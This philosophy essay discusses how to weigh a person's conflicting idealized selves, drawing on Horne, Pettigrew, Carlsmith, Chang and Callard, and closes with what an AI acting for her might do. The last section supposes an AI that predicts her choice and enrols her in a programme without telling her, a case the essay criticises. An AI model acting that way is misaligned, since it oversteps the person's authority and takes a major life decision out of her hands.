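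Horne replies that a self can start from very few values and still end up with many. People who reflect on what they care about look for ways to justify it, and this can give them new concerns. The whale-lover might come to care about fishing villages, the law of the sea and the children who will inherit the oceans. He adds that if we want richness, we need a reason to prefer a complicated life full of compromises to the single-minded pursuit of one ideal. It is hard to see how someone who bases Greenie's good entirely on her desires could give one. The selves closest to the actual person also wouldn't reliably be rich. If the actual Greenie were already obsessed with whales, the closest self might have the fewest values.

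Closeness is also attractive because a familiar self seems to have more authority over us than a strange one, and its advice is easier to understand. Horne accepts that we care about our present concerns in a special way because they are ours, but he expects most people's idealized selves to look very different from who they are now. On the kind of theory he discusses, a person's present attitudes are just psychological facts about her. He sees no way to explain why staying near them should matter without arguing in a circle or bringing in a value from outside.

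These arguments are weaker against using closeness to set weights than against using it as a tie-breaker. Equally close selves can be given equal weights, whereas a tie-breaker based on closeness can't choose between them. Giving the distant selves some weight also allows for the possibility that Maya's present outlook is wrong.

Measuring closeness, however, becomes a more serious problem. We can break a tie by knowing only which self is closer, but to set weights we also need to know how much closer it is and how to turn that into a share.

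For example, suppose the actual Maya rates the mixed life at 1, research at 0.8 and care at 0, and suppose we are willing to compare her scale with those of her idealized selves. Her ratings differ from the Scholar's by a total of 0.5 and from the Carer's by 2.1. If the weights are inversely proportional to these distances, the Scholar's weight is about 0.81. We might instead square each difference before adding, as statisticians often do, so that one large disagreement counts for more than several small ones. The distances are then 0.13 and 1.73, and the Scholar's weight is 0.93. The first bargain in the table would give research a 36% chance under the first formula and a 77% chance under the second, and nothing about Maya seems to favour either formula.

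### Counting the paths

Another proposal is to weight each self by the share of Maya's possible paths of reflection that lead to it. The motive is sensible, since if nearly every path led to the Scholar, we would suspect that research appealed to something stable in Maya. If only one odd sequence of books and conversations led to the Carer, we might think that self was an accident.

But the share depends on how we count. Suppose Maya's reflection includes a spell in a hospice, a spell in a laboratory and a year of travel, in any order. She ends up as the Carer if the hospice comes first, and as the Scholar otherwise. The hospice comes first in two of the six possible orders, so the Scholar's weight is 2/3. We could also describe the same time in the laboratory as two spells, one with a chemist and one with a biologist. The hospice then comes first in six of twenty-four orders, so the Scholar's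 weight is 3/4. This changes the outcome, because the mixed life has the highest weighted sum when the Scholar's weight is 2/3, and research has the highest when it is 3/4. This is the problem of the three Scholars again, except that we have duplicated part of a process instead of its result.

The problem is worse when the processes are of different kinds. Suppose one method of idealization gives Maya all the facts at once and always produces the Scholar. Another introduces them gradually in one of ten orders, nine of which produce the Carer and one the Scholar. If we give the two methods equal weight, the Scholar's share is (1 + 0.1)/2, or 0.55. If we give all eleven processes equal weight, it is 2/11, or about 0.18. Under a majority vote, Maya would therefore do research if the methods are weighted equally, but look after others if the processes are.

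Philosophers of probability have long had trouble with the similar idea that we should treat all possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any. The answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. But there we may eventually learn from more evidence which possibility is actual, whereas Maya won't find out that one of the eleven processes was the real one.

Instead of counting, we could ask how likely Maya is to go through each process in real life, which would give definite numbers, at least in principle. But she might be more likely to start in the laboratory only because the hospice is on an inconvenient bus route. It would be strange to give the Scholar more authority over her life for that reason. We could require reflection to be free of such accidents, but then we would need some other way to decide how often each process occurs.

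Even if everyone agreed on an endpoint's share, it might not measure what we wanted. Many paths can lead to the same endpoint because it suits the person, but also because it is hard to leave. If most long explorations of possible lives included a few nights in a casino, and most people who went kept wanting to gamble, a large share of Maya's endpoints would be gamblers. A defender of this proposal could exclude addictive experiences, but he would have to say what distinguishes an addiction from a discovery. If he can already tell which endpoints are discoveries, he may not need to count them.

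The same difficulty affects Williams's rule *Randomize*. Maya can't work out what proportion of her standards favour research until she knows how many standards she has.

### What the actual self endorses

Maya might instead weight each of her idealized selves by how much she trusts it. The weights would then at least have a clear meaning, because they would reflect her own attitude. Nobody would have to count possible Scholars or measure distances between outlooks.

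Weighting selves by endorsement differs from weighting them by closeness, because people don't always want to stay as they are. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything he reads, watches and does, and thinks joining in his friends' jokes would be a waste of time. Still, he would like to value seriousness slightly less, and he thinks his friend Gail has the balance right. Weighting Giang's selves by closeness favors the most serious ones, while weighting them by endorsement favors those more like Gail.

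Giang's wish to be less serious seems a good reason to give the Gail-like selves more weight than closeness alone would, but not to ignore closeness altogether. Pettigrew rejects a theory that lets a person's preferences about her own values settle choices between future selves, because it gives those preferences a veto over all her others. The same objection applies here, because Giang's seriousness is also one of his attitudes. It has shaped his life for thirty years, while he may have picked up the wish last week from a magazine.

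Endorsement is also easy to manipulate. If Maya has seen the table and wants the mixed life, she can declare that she trusts the Scholar at 0.7, and the first bargain will give it to her. If she would rather do research, she can declare 0.9 and hope for a favourable draw. The calculation then only makes her existing preference look impartial. We could ask her to commit to the weights before she knows their consequences, but then she would have little basis for trusting her advisors, because she wouldn't know what they would have her do.

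### Weights for past and future selves

The second part of Pettigrew's book is about weights, though his weights are for a person's past, present and future selves. He finds almost no weights that rationality requires or forbids, and describes the few constraints he accepts as closer to moral ones. He instead offers considerations that a person may find useful when setting her weights, all of which develop Parfit's idea that we should care more about the selves we are more closely connected to.

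One kind of connection between selves is sacrifice. Blandine wanted to be a musician for years, but has recently lost interest and wants to study particle physics. On the same day, a university offers her a place and some friends invite her to join a band. Many philosophers would say she should ignore what she used to want. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose grandmother gave up painting and country walks to educate her, and hoped she would go to university. Roshni leans very slightly against going. Now that her grandmother has died, Pettigrew thinks Roshni owes her grandmother's wishes some weight, probably enough to tip the balance. Similarly, if the young Blandine stayed at home to study so that she would have a good choice later, while her friends went bowling, the present Blandine owes her earlier self's wishes some weight.

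Shared memories and beliefs also connect a person's selves. People generally prefer good things sooner, and the risk of dying first explains only a little of this. For that risk alone to explain why someone would take one block of chocolate today over two next week, she would have to think she had about a 50% chance of dying within the week, assuming she values the second block as much as the first. Pettigrew prefers Parfit's explanation that we care less about our more distant future selves because we have less in common with them, much as we care less about strangers than about friends.

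The last connection is shared values, and here Pettigrew has an argument against equal weights that he calls the Stoic objection. Suppose you live in an oppressive society and can either campaign to reform it or let yourself come to approve of it. Adapting is worth 2 to your past self, 2 to your present self and 9 to your contented future self, while campaigning is worth 4 to each. With equal weights, adapting averages 13/3 and beats campaigning, which averages 4. Pettigrew finds it intolerable that someone should change her values to suit an oppressive society when she could have changed the society. If we give half the weight to the present self and a quarter to each of the others, adapting falls to 3.75 and campaigning wins.

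He therefore suggests giving more weight to the present self and to other selves with similar values. Only values that bear on the decision should count. For example, it doesn't matter whether a future self would share your opinion of George Eliot as Prime Minister in the 2020s, because you are certain she won't hold that office.

Not all of this carries over to idealized selves. The Scholar and the Carer have made no sacrifices for Maya, since neither has ever done anything. Shared memories don't give her a reason to weight them differently either, because both know everything that has happened to her. Memories might matter if we started the idealizations at different ages, as in Muehlhauser and Williamson's parliament. A Scholar who developed from Maya at twenty wouldn't remember living through her thirties, so on Pettigrew's grounds the present Maya might give that Scholar less weight.

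Shared values carry over better as a basis for weights. If Maya had to give equal weight to a self whose outlook repelled her and one she admired, she might feel that the result had nothing to do with her. Pettigrew raises this worry about equal weights, and Greenie would have good reason to raise it about her eco-terrorist. Pettigrew's restriction to relevant values also helps with one of Horne's questions about closeness, because Maya can ignore values that don't bear on her choice of career. The restriction doesn't settle whether she should square the differences.

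But Pettigrew's future selves, such as Blandine the physicist and Blandine the musician, just want different things, and nobody has suggested that either is better informed. Maya's idealized selves, by contrast, may differ from her because they know something she doesn't. If the Carer seems distant only because Maya has never sat with a dying patient, that distance is no reason to listen to the Carer less. Pettigrew's argument supports discounting the Carer for differences that would remain after Maya understood the Carer's reasons, but Maya may find it hard to tell which differences those are.

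Weights that depend on closeness also change as the person does. After five years in a laboratory, Maya will probably resemble the Scholar more, so the Scholar's weight will rise and her next decision will favour research more strongly. In Pettigrew's terms, her preferences may switch, which can cost her money. He gives the example of someone who turns down a free ticket to one musical in the morning and pays for a ticket to another, then pays again in the afternoon to swap. He denies that this makes her irrational, because she has no particular reason to expect that unlucky series of offers, and no fixed set of preferences would have served her better in every decision she might face.

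That seems a fair defence of changing one's mind, but it is less reassuring in the case of the Carer, whose weight falls because Maya has already decided against her once. If the Carer had a claim to a share, it would be grossly unfair to shrink that share each time she lost. If she is only a standard, nobody is treated unfairly, but Maya's first decision would still have a much larger effect than its merits justified.

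### Asking the selves about the weights

Maya could ask her idealized selves how much weight each should have, since they know more than she does, but they may disagree about that too. Suppose the Scholar recommends a weight of 0.9 for herself and 0.1 for the Carer, while the Carer recommends 0.2 for the Scholar and 0.8 for herself. To combine these recommendations, Maya needs to know how much weight to give each one, which is what she was asking them.

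She could start with equal weights and average the recommendations, which would give the Scholar a weight of (0.9 + 0.2)/2, or 0.55. She could then average the recommendations again using that weight, which gives 0.585. With each repetition the Scholar's weight gets closer to 2/3, and this happens from any other starting point as well. If the Scholar had begun at 0.9, her weight would have fallen to 0.83, then to 0.78, and eventually toward 2/3.

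This method rewards stubbornness, although it seems to escape the regress by making the starting weights irrelevant. The Scholar ends up with twice the Carer's weight only because the Carer was willing to concede 0.2 and the Scholar conceded 0.1. If the Carer had also conceded 0.1, they would have ended with equal weights. Full information doesn't obviously make a self more or less generous, so the result may reflect a difference in temperament that has nothing to do with how Maya should live.

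The method also assumes that Maya should average the recommendations. Under a majority vote, a Scholar who began with 0.55 would impose her figure of 0.9. If Maya asks the selves which rule to use, they can disagree about that as well, and she will need another rule to settle it. Averaging also leaves Maya's starting weights unchanged, however many times she repeats it, if each self recommends all the weight for herself.

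## Letting the actual person choose

The actual Maya can end this regress by choosing which of her idealized selves to follow. Horne recommends this as an alternative to a vote among those selves. If Maya chooses, nobody has to set weights to divide influence among them.

### The trusteeship solution

Horne proposes what he calls the trusteeship solution, under which a person should do what one of her idealized selves would want her to do. That self is the one she would choose to be if she knew about all of them.

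In Maya's case, we first idealize her in every way that meets the conditions for being ideal. We then suppose that the actual Maya, with her present limitations, could look over the resulting selves. Horne knows that nobody could really do this. Because these selves are equally ideal, none has automatic authority over her, and she may pick whichever appeals to her most. If she would pick the Scholar, she should do what the Scholar wants for her, and the Carer's opinion no longer matters.

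The chosen self is a trustee because it acts on its own judgment of what is good for Maya, whereas a delegate would only carry out her instructions. The Scholar would make a poor delegate because she disagrees with the actual Maya about many things, and idealizing would have been pointless if she didn't.

Maya chooses between selves rather than careers, which gives her more information. She might find research unattractive on its own, but change her mind when she sees how the Scholar would combine it with teaching and long summers near her grandmother. Horne allows that one very strong desire could still decide her choice by ruling out every self who would advise against satisfying it.

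Horne thinks a person is more likely to care about the advice of a self she would have picked than about the result of a vote. He argues that even someone who found all her idealized selves unappealing would be better off choosing among them than having no choice, because choosing gives her ownership of her life. He expects such people to be rare, since every idealized self starts from the person's own desires.

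He also claims that people already do something like this. They pick role models, or turn down a high-powered job because they don't want to become the sort of person who succeeds in it. They warn a friend that she might not like who she is turning into. These examples show that people think about who they will be as well as what they will do. They are weaker evidence for the whole proposal, because someone who turns down a job has usually compared only two or three versions of herself, none of them fully informed.

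### Changing trustees

Suppose Maya chooses the Scholar in January, and in March she starts living as the Carer would want. Horne argues that Maya can go wrong by switching, even though the Carer was a legitimate candidate in January, because the Carer of January is no longer a candidate in March. By then, Maya's idealized selves are idealizations of someone who has committed herself to research, moved to a university town and paid £6,000 in fees. Maya may follow one of these selves who still favours care after taking the broken commitment and the lost fees into account, but she would be making a mistake if the only self who favours care ignores everything since January.

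How much this protects Maya depends on what she values. In an earlier example, she turned down a research post for care, then gave up care for the same post at £500 a year less. By the second choice, she could no longer get the extra £500. A fully informed self who loves research and places no value on keeping commitments would tell her to take the post. Each choice follows a self who was ideal at the time, but together the choices lose her £500 a year. Williams's rule, which drops the standards that a choice goes against, would prevent this. Horne could add a similar rule, but it would limit the person's freedom to choose again.

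### Advisors without authority

Carlsmith gives the actual person even more freedom. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines that compute something no ordinary human could understand. Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and the giant version of him says that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he were idealized in the same way. But he regards his potential agreement as one more fact about himself, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

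Part of Carlsmith's argument concerns what happens when idealization is finished. Suppose Maya should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has it. Under the theory, she should do what a fully informed Maya would do, which is exactly what she is trying to decide. Somebody eventually has to make a choice that doesn't copy another choice. He thinks a person has to make such choices throughout the process, not only at the end.

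The argument shows that somebody must choose in this way, but not that the less informed Maya should be the one to do it. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out a full account, but he expects such choices to differ from arbitrary picking, partly because they don't leave the person indifferent.

Horne requires Maya to pick one of her idealized selves, and the self she picks determines what she has reason to do. Carlsmith would let her refuse them all, even if every method of idealization led to the same self. One of his friends was distressed by the thought that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self, along with the parts of him that produced it.

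This freedom doesn't make every choice correct. A man who wants gin is still wrong to drink petrol that he mistakes for gin, because it isn't what he wants. Carlsmith's claim is about what to want for its own sake, where he thinks there is no independent fact to get wrong.

He still finds imaginary advisors useful. He pictures a ghostly copy of himself that can travel anywhere and see how his actions affect other people. If it told him not to do something, he would usually listen. He trusts the ghost less as it copies itself, founds a civilization and becomes harder to understand. Maya could treat the Scholar and the Carer the same way, deferring to each only as far as she can understand that self's reasons.

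### Commitment

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, explains how Maya's choice could be better than a coin toss even if it doesn't discover anything. She discusses options that are on a par, such as a career in philosophy, which offers intellectual excitement, and one in law, which offers financial security.

Chang distinguishes two kinds of reason. Given reasons come from facts that don't depend on a person's will, which may include facts about what would satisfy her desires. Will-based reasons come from her commitments. When the given reasons for two options are on a par, she can commit to some feature of one option, such as the excitement of philosophy, and so create a new reason to choose it. She may then have most reason to become a philosopher, while someone in the same position who commits to financial security has most reason to become a lawyer. People can also drift into an option without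 committing to it, perhaps because it is easy or would please their parents. Chang thinks many law students have done this, and that drifting is rational too.

Commitment would give Maya a reason to carry on when an experiment fails, which a coin toss can't do. But Chang also holds that a person can undo a commitment at any time, even a moment after making it. If Maya no longer cares about research when the experiment fails, the reason she created is gone too. She is left only with reasons that arose along the way, such as her promises to colleagues.

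It isn't clear that this theory applies to Maya. Chang treats indeterminacy separately, and argues that if there is no fact about what someone should do, she may always settle it arbitrarily. There is no fact about which of Maya's selves is right, so by this classification she may simply toss a coin. One could still apply Chang's theory to her by arguing that research and care are on a par for her, and that this explains why her selves disagree. Or one could say that Maya may toss a coin but may also commit, since permission to settle something arbitrarily doesn't rule out settling it in a better way. The second argument seems plausible to anyone who has made such a choice, but it goes beyond what Chang argues.

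Chang and Horne also disagree about the limits on choice. Chang thinks commitments work only within the limits that given reasons set, so nobody can give herself a reason to murder by committing to it. Horne imagines Greenie looking over her candidates and realizing that the eco-terrorist is what she has always been looking for. He uses the example to show that people needn't choose the most familiar self. But on his theory, Greenie then has reason to blow up power stations. Many people will think this counts against the theory, though any view that derives all of a person's reasons from her own desires may have to accept something similar.

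### Where new values come from

Carlsmith describes choices like Maya's as acts of self-creation. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson to explain why it is hard to see how such acts are possible. If a person's new value follows from values she already has, she has only worked out the consequences of who she was. If it doesn't, it came to her by accident or from outside, so she didn't bring about the change herself.

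Suppose Maya chooses the Carer because she already values kindness more than knowledge. Her choice then only reveals a preference that her idealization should already have included. But if nothing she values favours the Carer, it is hard to say how her choice differs from a coin toss.

Callard applies the dilemma to Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between joining the French Resistance and staying with his mother. If he already cares deeply about both, he doesn't create a value by choosing his mother. His existing values could have developed either way. Maya's case is fairly similar if she already loves both studying and looking after people. Whichever self she chooses has a basis in her current values, even though they don't require that choice, and the trusteeship solution needs only that basis. The dilemma is more serious for someone who has never been on a boat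 and is considering an idealized self devoted to sailing.

Callard's own solution is to deny that the earlier self sets the standards. When someone resolves to stop smoking, her earlier self has an advantage over her later self, who will be craving a cigarette. But someone who is starting to appreciate classical music has no such advantage over her later self, who will love it. She has an inkling that there is something worth hearing, and she tries to understand it better by going to concerts and imitating people who know more. Callard calls this aspiration. The aspirant succeeds or fails by the standards of the person she is trying to become.

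If this is right, Horne asks the actual self to choose between lives whose value she can't yet fully appreciate. This view also suggests another way to understand role models. A student may follow an experienced nurse precisely because she can't yet say what is good about the way the nurse works. Horne's Maya surveys her candidates before picking one, but an aspiring Maya would learn what she had chosen only as she became that person.

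But Maya can't use aspiration to decide whom to become, because whichever later self she sets out to be, researcher or carer, sets the standard. She has an inkling of both lives, and only the present Maya can decide which to pursue.

### Choosing a judge while confused

If we don't trust Maya to say what is good for her, it seems odd to trust her to choose who will say it. Horne himself states this objection forcefully, calling the actual self an "unimpressive specimen".

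He replies that idealization has already removed the bad candidates, so Maya may reasonably follow any self that remains. Similarly, a patient who knows no medicine can safely choose her own surgeon if the hospital employs only competent ones.

This reply shows that Maya can't choose a bad trustee by the theory's own standards. But it also implies that she can't choose an especially good one, and that a coin would have picked an equally ideal self. So her choice must matter for reasons other than her skill as a judge, namely that the life is hers and perhaps that she will find it easier to follow a plan she chose. These seem to be good reasons to let her choose, but they don't show that the self she chooses is more likely to be right.

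A confused person can also choose a well-informed self for a bad reason. Suppose Maya hates noise and picks the Scholar because she thinks laboratories are quiet. The Scholar knows they are noisy and recommends research for other reasons. The Scholar's advice is sound, but Maya would change her mind if she spent a day in a laboratory.

We could correct Maya's mistakes before she chooses, but then we have to decide how many. If we correct them all, we have idealized her again, and there is more than one way to do that. Carlsmith had the same trouble with every stopping point he considered. If ten copies of him thought for a thousand years and checked one another's reasoning, he could still ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

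A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested taking small steps, each of which the person can approve before going further. Carlsmith agreed that this was a useful heuristic. It would deal with the noisy laboratory, because Maya would surely want to know about the noise before choosing a career. But the reader expected small steps to become much less useful once a person had fixed the most obvious problems. Maya would probably still have to choose between the Scholar and the Carer.

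### If the choice is also indeterminate

The trusteeship solution works only if there is a fact about which self Maya would choose. Horne accepts that if this choice were indeterminate too, the original problem would remain. He assumes the actual self would respond in a definite way, but there are reasons to doubt this.

If Maya had a hundred idealized selves, she would have to meet them in some order, and somebody would have to decide how to describe them. Even with two selves, she might favour whichever spoke last, and neither order is correct. She might also choose the Carer after reading letters from patients, but the Scholar after reading about discoveries. Trying to settle this by counting how many presentations favour each self would raise the same problem as counting paths of reflection.

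If we instead imagine that Maya grasps every candidate fully and at once, we have to give her the single standpoint that Rosati doubted anyone could occupy. And if Maya could occupy it, she would no longer be the limited person whose choice was supposed to count.

A defender of choice could reply that what matters is the choice Maya actually makes. She will choose something next Tuesday, even if there is no fact about what she would choose after an impossible survey. Carlsmith and Chang both have actual choices in mind. But until Tuesday there may be no answer to which life she should choose, and many theorists hoped that idealization would supply one.

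Another reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that nobody can choose her advisors from an infinite distance, because whom she listens to depends on whom she happens to meet and how she consults them. Carlsmith replied that the disagreement between possible selves looks different once a person takes responsibility for the decision and stops expecting her advisors to define the right answer. He said he hadn't meant the imaginary advisors to remove the disagreement. His reply seems true when Maya decides for herself, but it is less reassuring if her parents or a machine decide which self has the final say.

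### Choosing a procedure

Maya may be unable to choose between her selves but able to choose how to decide. She could imagine them bargaining, toss a coin or set up a parliament, and accept the result because she chose the method. This mixed position is an inference from the views above, and Horne doesn't propose it. Carlsmith comes close when he tells a reader that the procedure is ultimately up to the person. He also notes that people who can't agree on a voting rule may still agree to reject one that makes everyone lose horribly.

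On the mixed position, the weights come from Maya's own choice. She can give the Scholar and the Carer half each because she wants both to count, without having to show that either has a claim. She may also care more about the result than if a theorist had imposed the method on her.

But if she treats the selves as standards of her good, she has reason to avoid some procedures. If the selves have equal weight, for example, both would rather she led the mixed life than tossed a coin, and it is hard to see what reason she could have to ignore them.

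The result has authority only because Maya gives it authority, so she can withdraw it. If the coin lands on care and she is dismayed, she may conclude that she wanted research all along. This would be unfair to the Carer only if the idealized selves had claims of their own.

### What an AI should do on her behalf

If authority comes from the actual person, an AI acting for Maya should first ask her. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang defends this step for options that are on a par, arguing that designers should build machines that recognize such choices and bring a human into the decision. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she warns that forcing a ranking on these options distorts our values, and that acting on the distortion at scale produces misalignment. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes the project she now leads on how AI systems should handle difficult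 choices.

An AI might be able to predict Maya's answer without asking her. According to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Chang thinks a machine could predict a commitment, but that its values and ours will diverge unless the human actually makes the commitment. Horne wasn't writing about machines, but his theory seems to imply that a correct prediction would be enough. It says that Maya should follow the self she would choose, so an AI that predicted her choice correctly could enrol her in a research programme without telling her, and she would be doing what she had reason to do. This fits badly with Horne's own point about ownership, because a choice that a machine made for Maya doesn't give her much ownership of her life, even if she would have made the same choice.

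Chang's case for asking may not cover Maya either. Chang says that when a machine faces uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, nothing about the options themselves rules out flipping a coin. If Maya's good is indeterminate, a machine could flip one for her. The rest of the argument still suggests two good reasons to ask her. She has to live the life, and a machine may not be able to tell indeterminacy from parity. For a career, either reason seems enough. But Chang thinks even choosing a toaster oven can be a hard choice, and an AI that asked Maya about every household purchase would soon be unbearable. She could give it standing instructions for small choices. For large ones, it could introduce the selves in more than one order and tell her if her answer changed.

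If Maya isn't ready to answer, the AI should keep her options open. Yudkowsky defended this for cases where a person's extrapolated volition has a large spread. Suppose Maya must reply to a research programme by June and a care course by September. The AI could ask the university to hold her research place until September, even if this cost her a deposit. But it can't keep both options open for ever, because she lives neither life while she waits, and after enough years she will have ended up in a third one without choosing it.

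The AI should use a fallback rule only when Maya can't choose, for instance if she is unconscious when both deadlines arrive. This step is an inference. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to stop and call a programmer in the worst cases, but if the AI stops here, Maya loses both places, and a programmer has no special authority over her career. If she endorsed a procedure while she was well, the AI should use that. Otherwise it should rule out any option that is worse than another by both selves' standards, then favour options she can easily reverse. A year combining study with care work might be a sensible default. If no such compromise is available, the AI could draw lots between the two places and accept the one drawn, which Maya could keep or give up when she wakes up.
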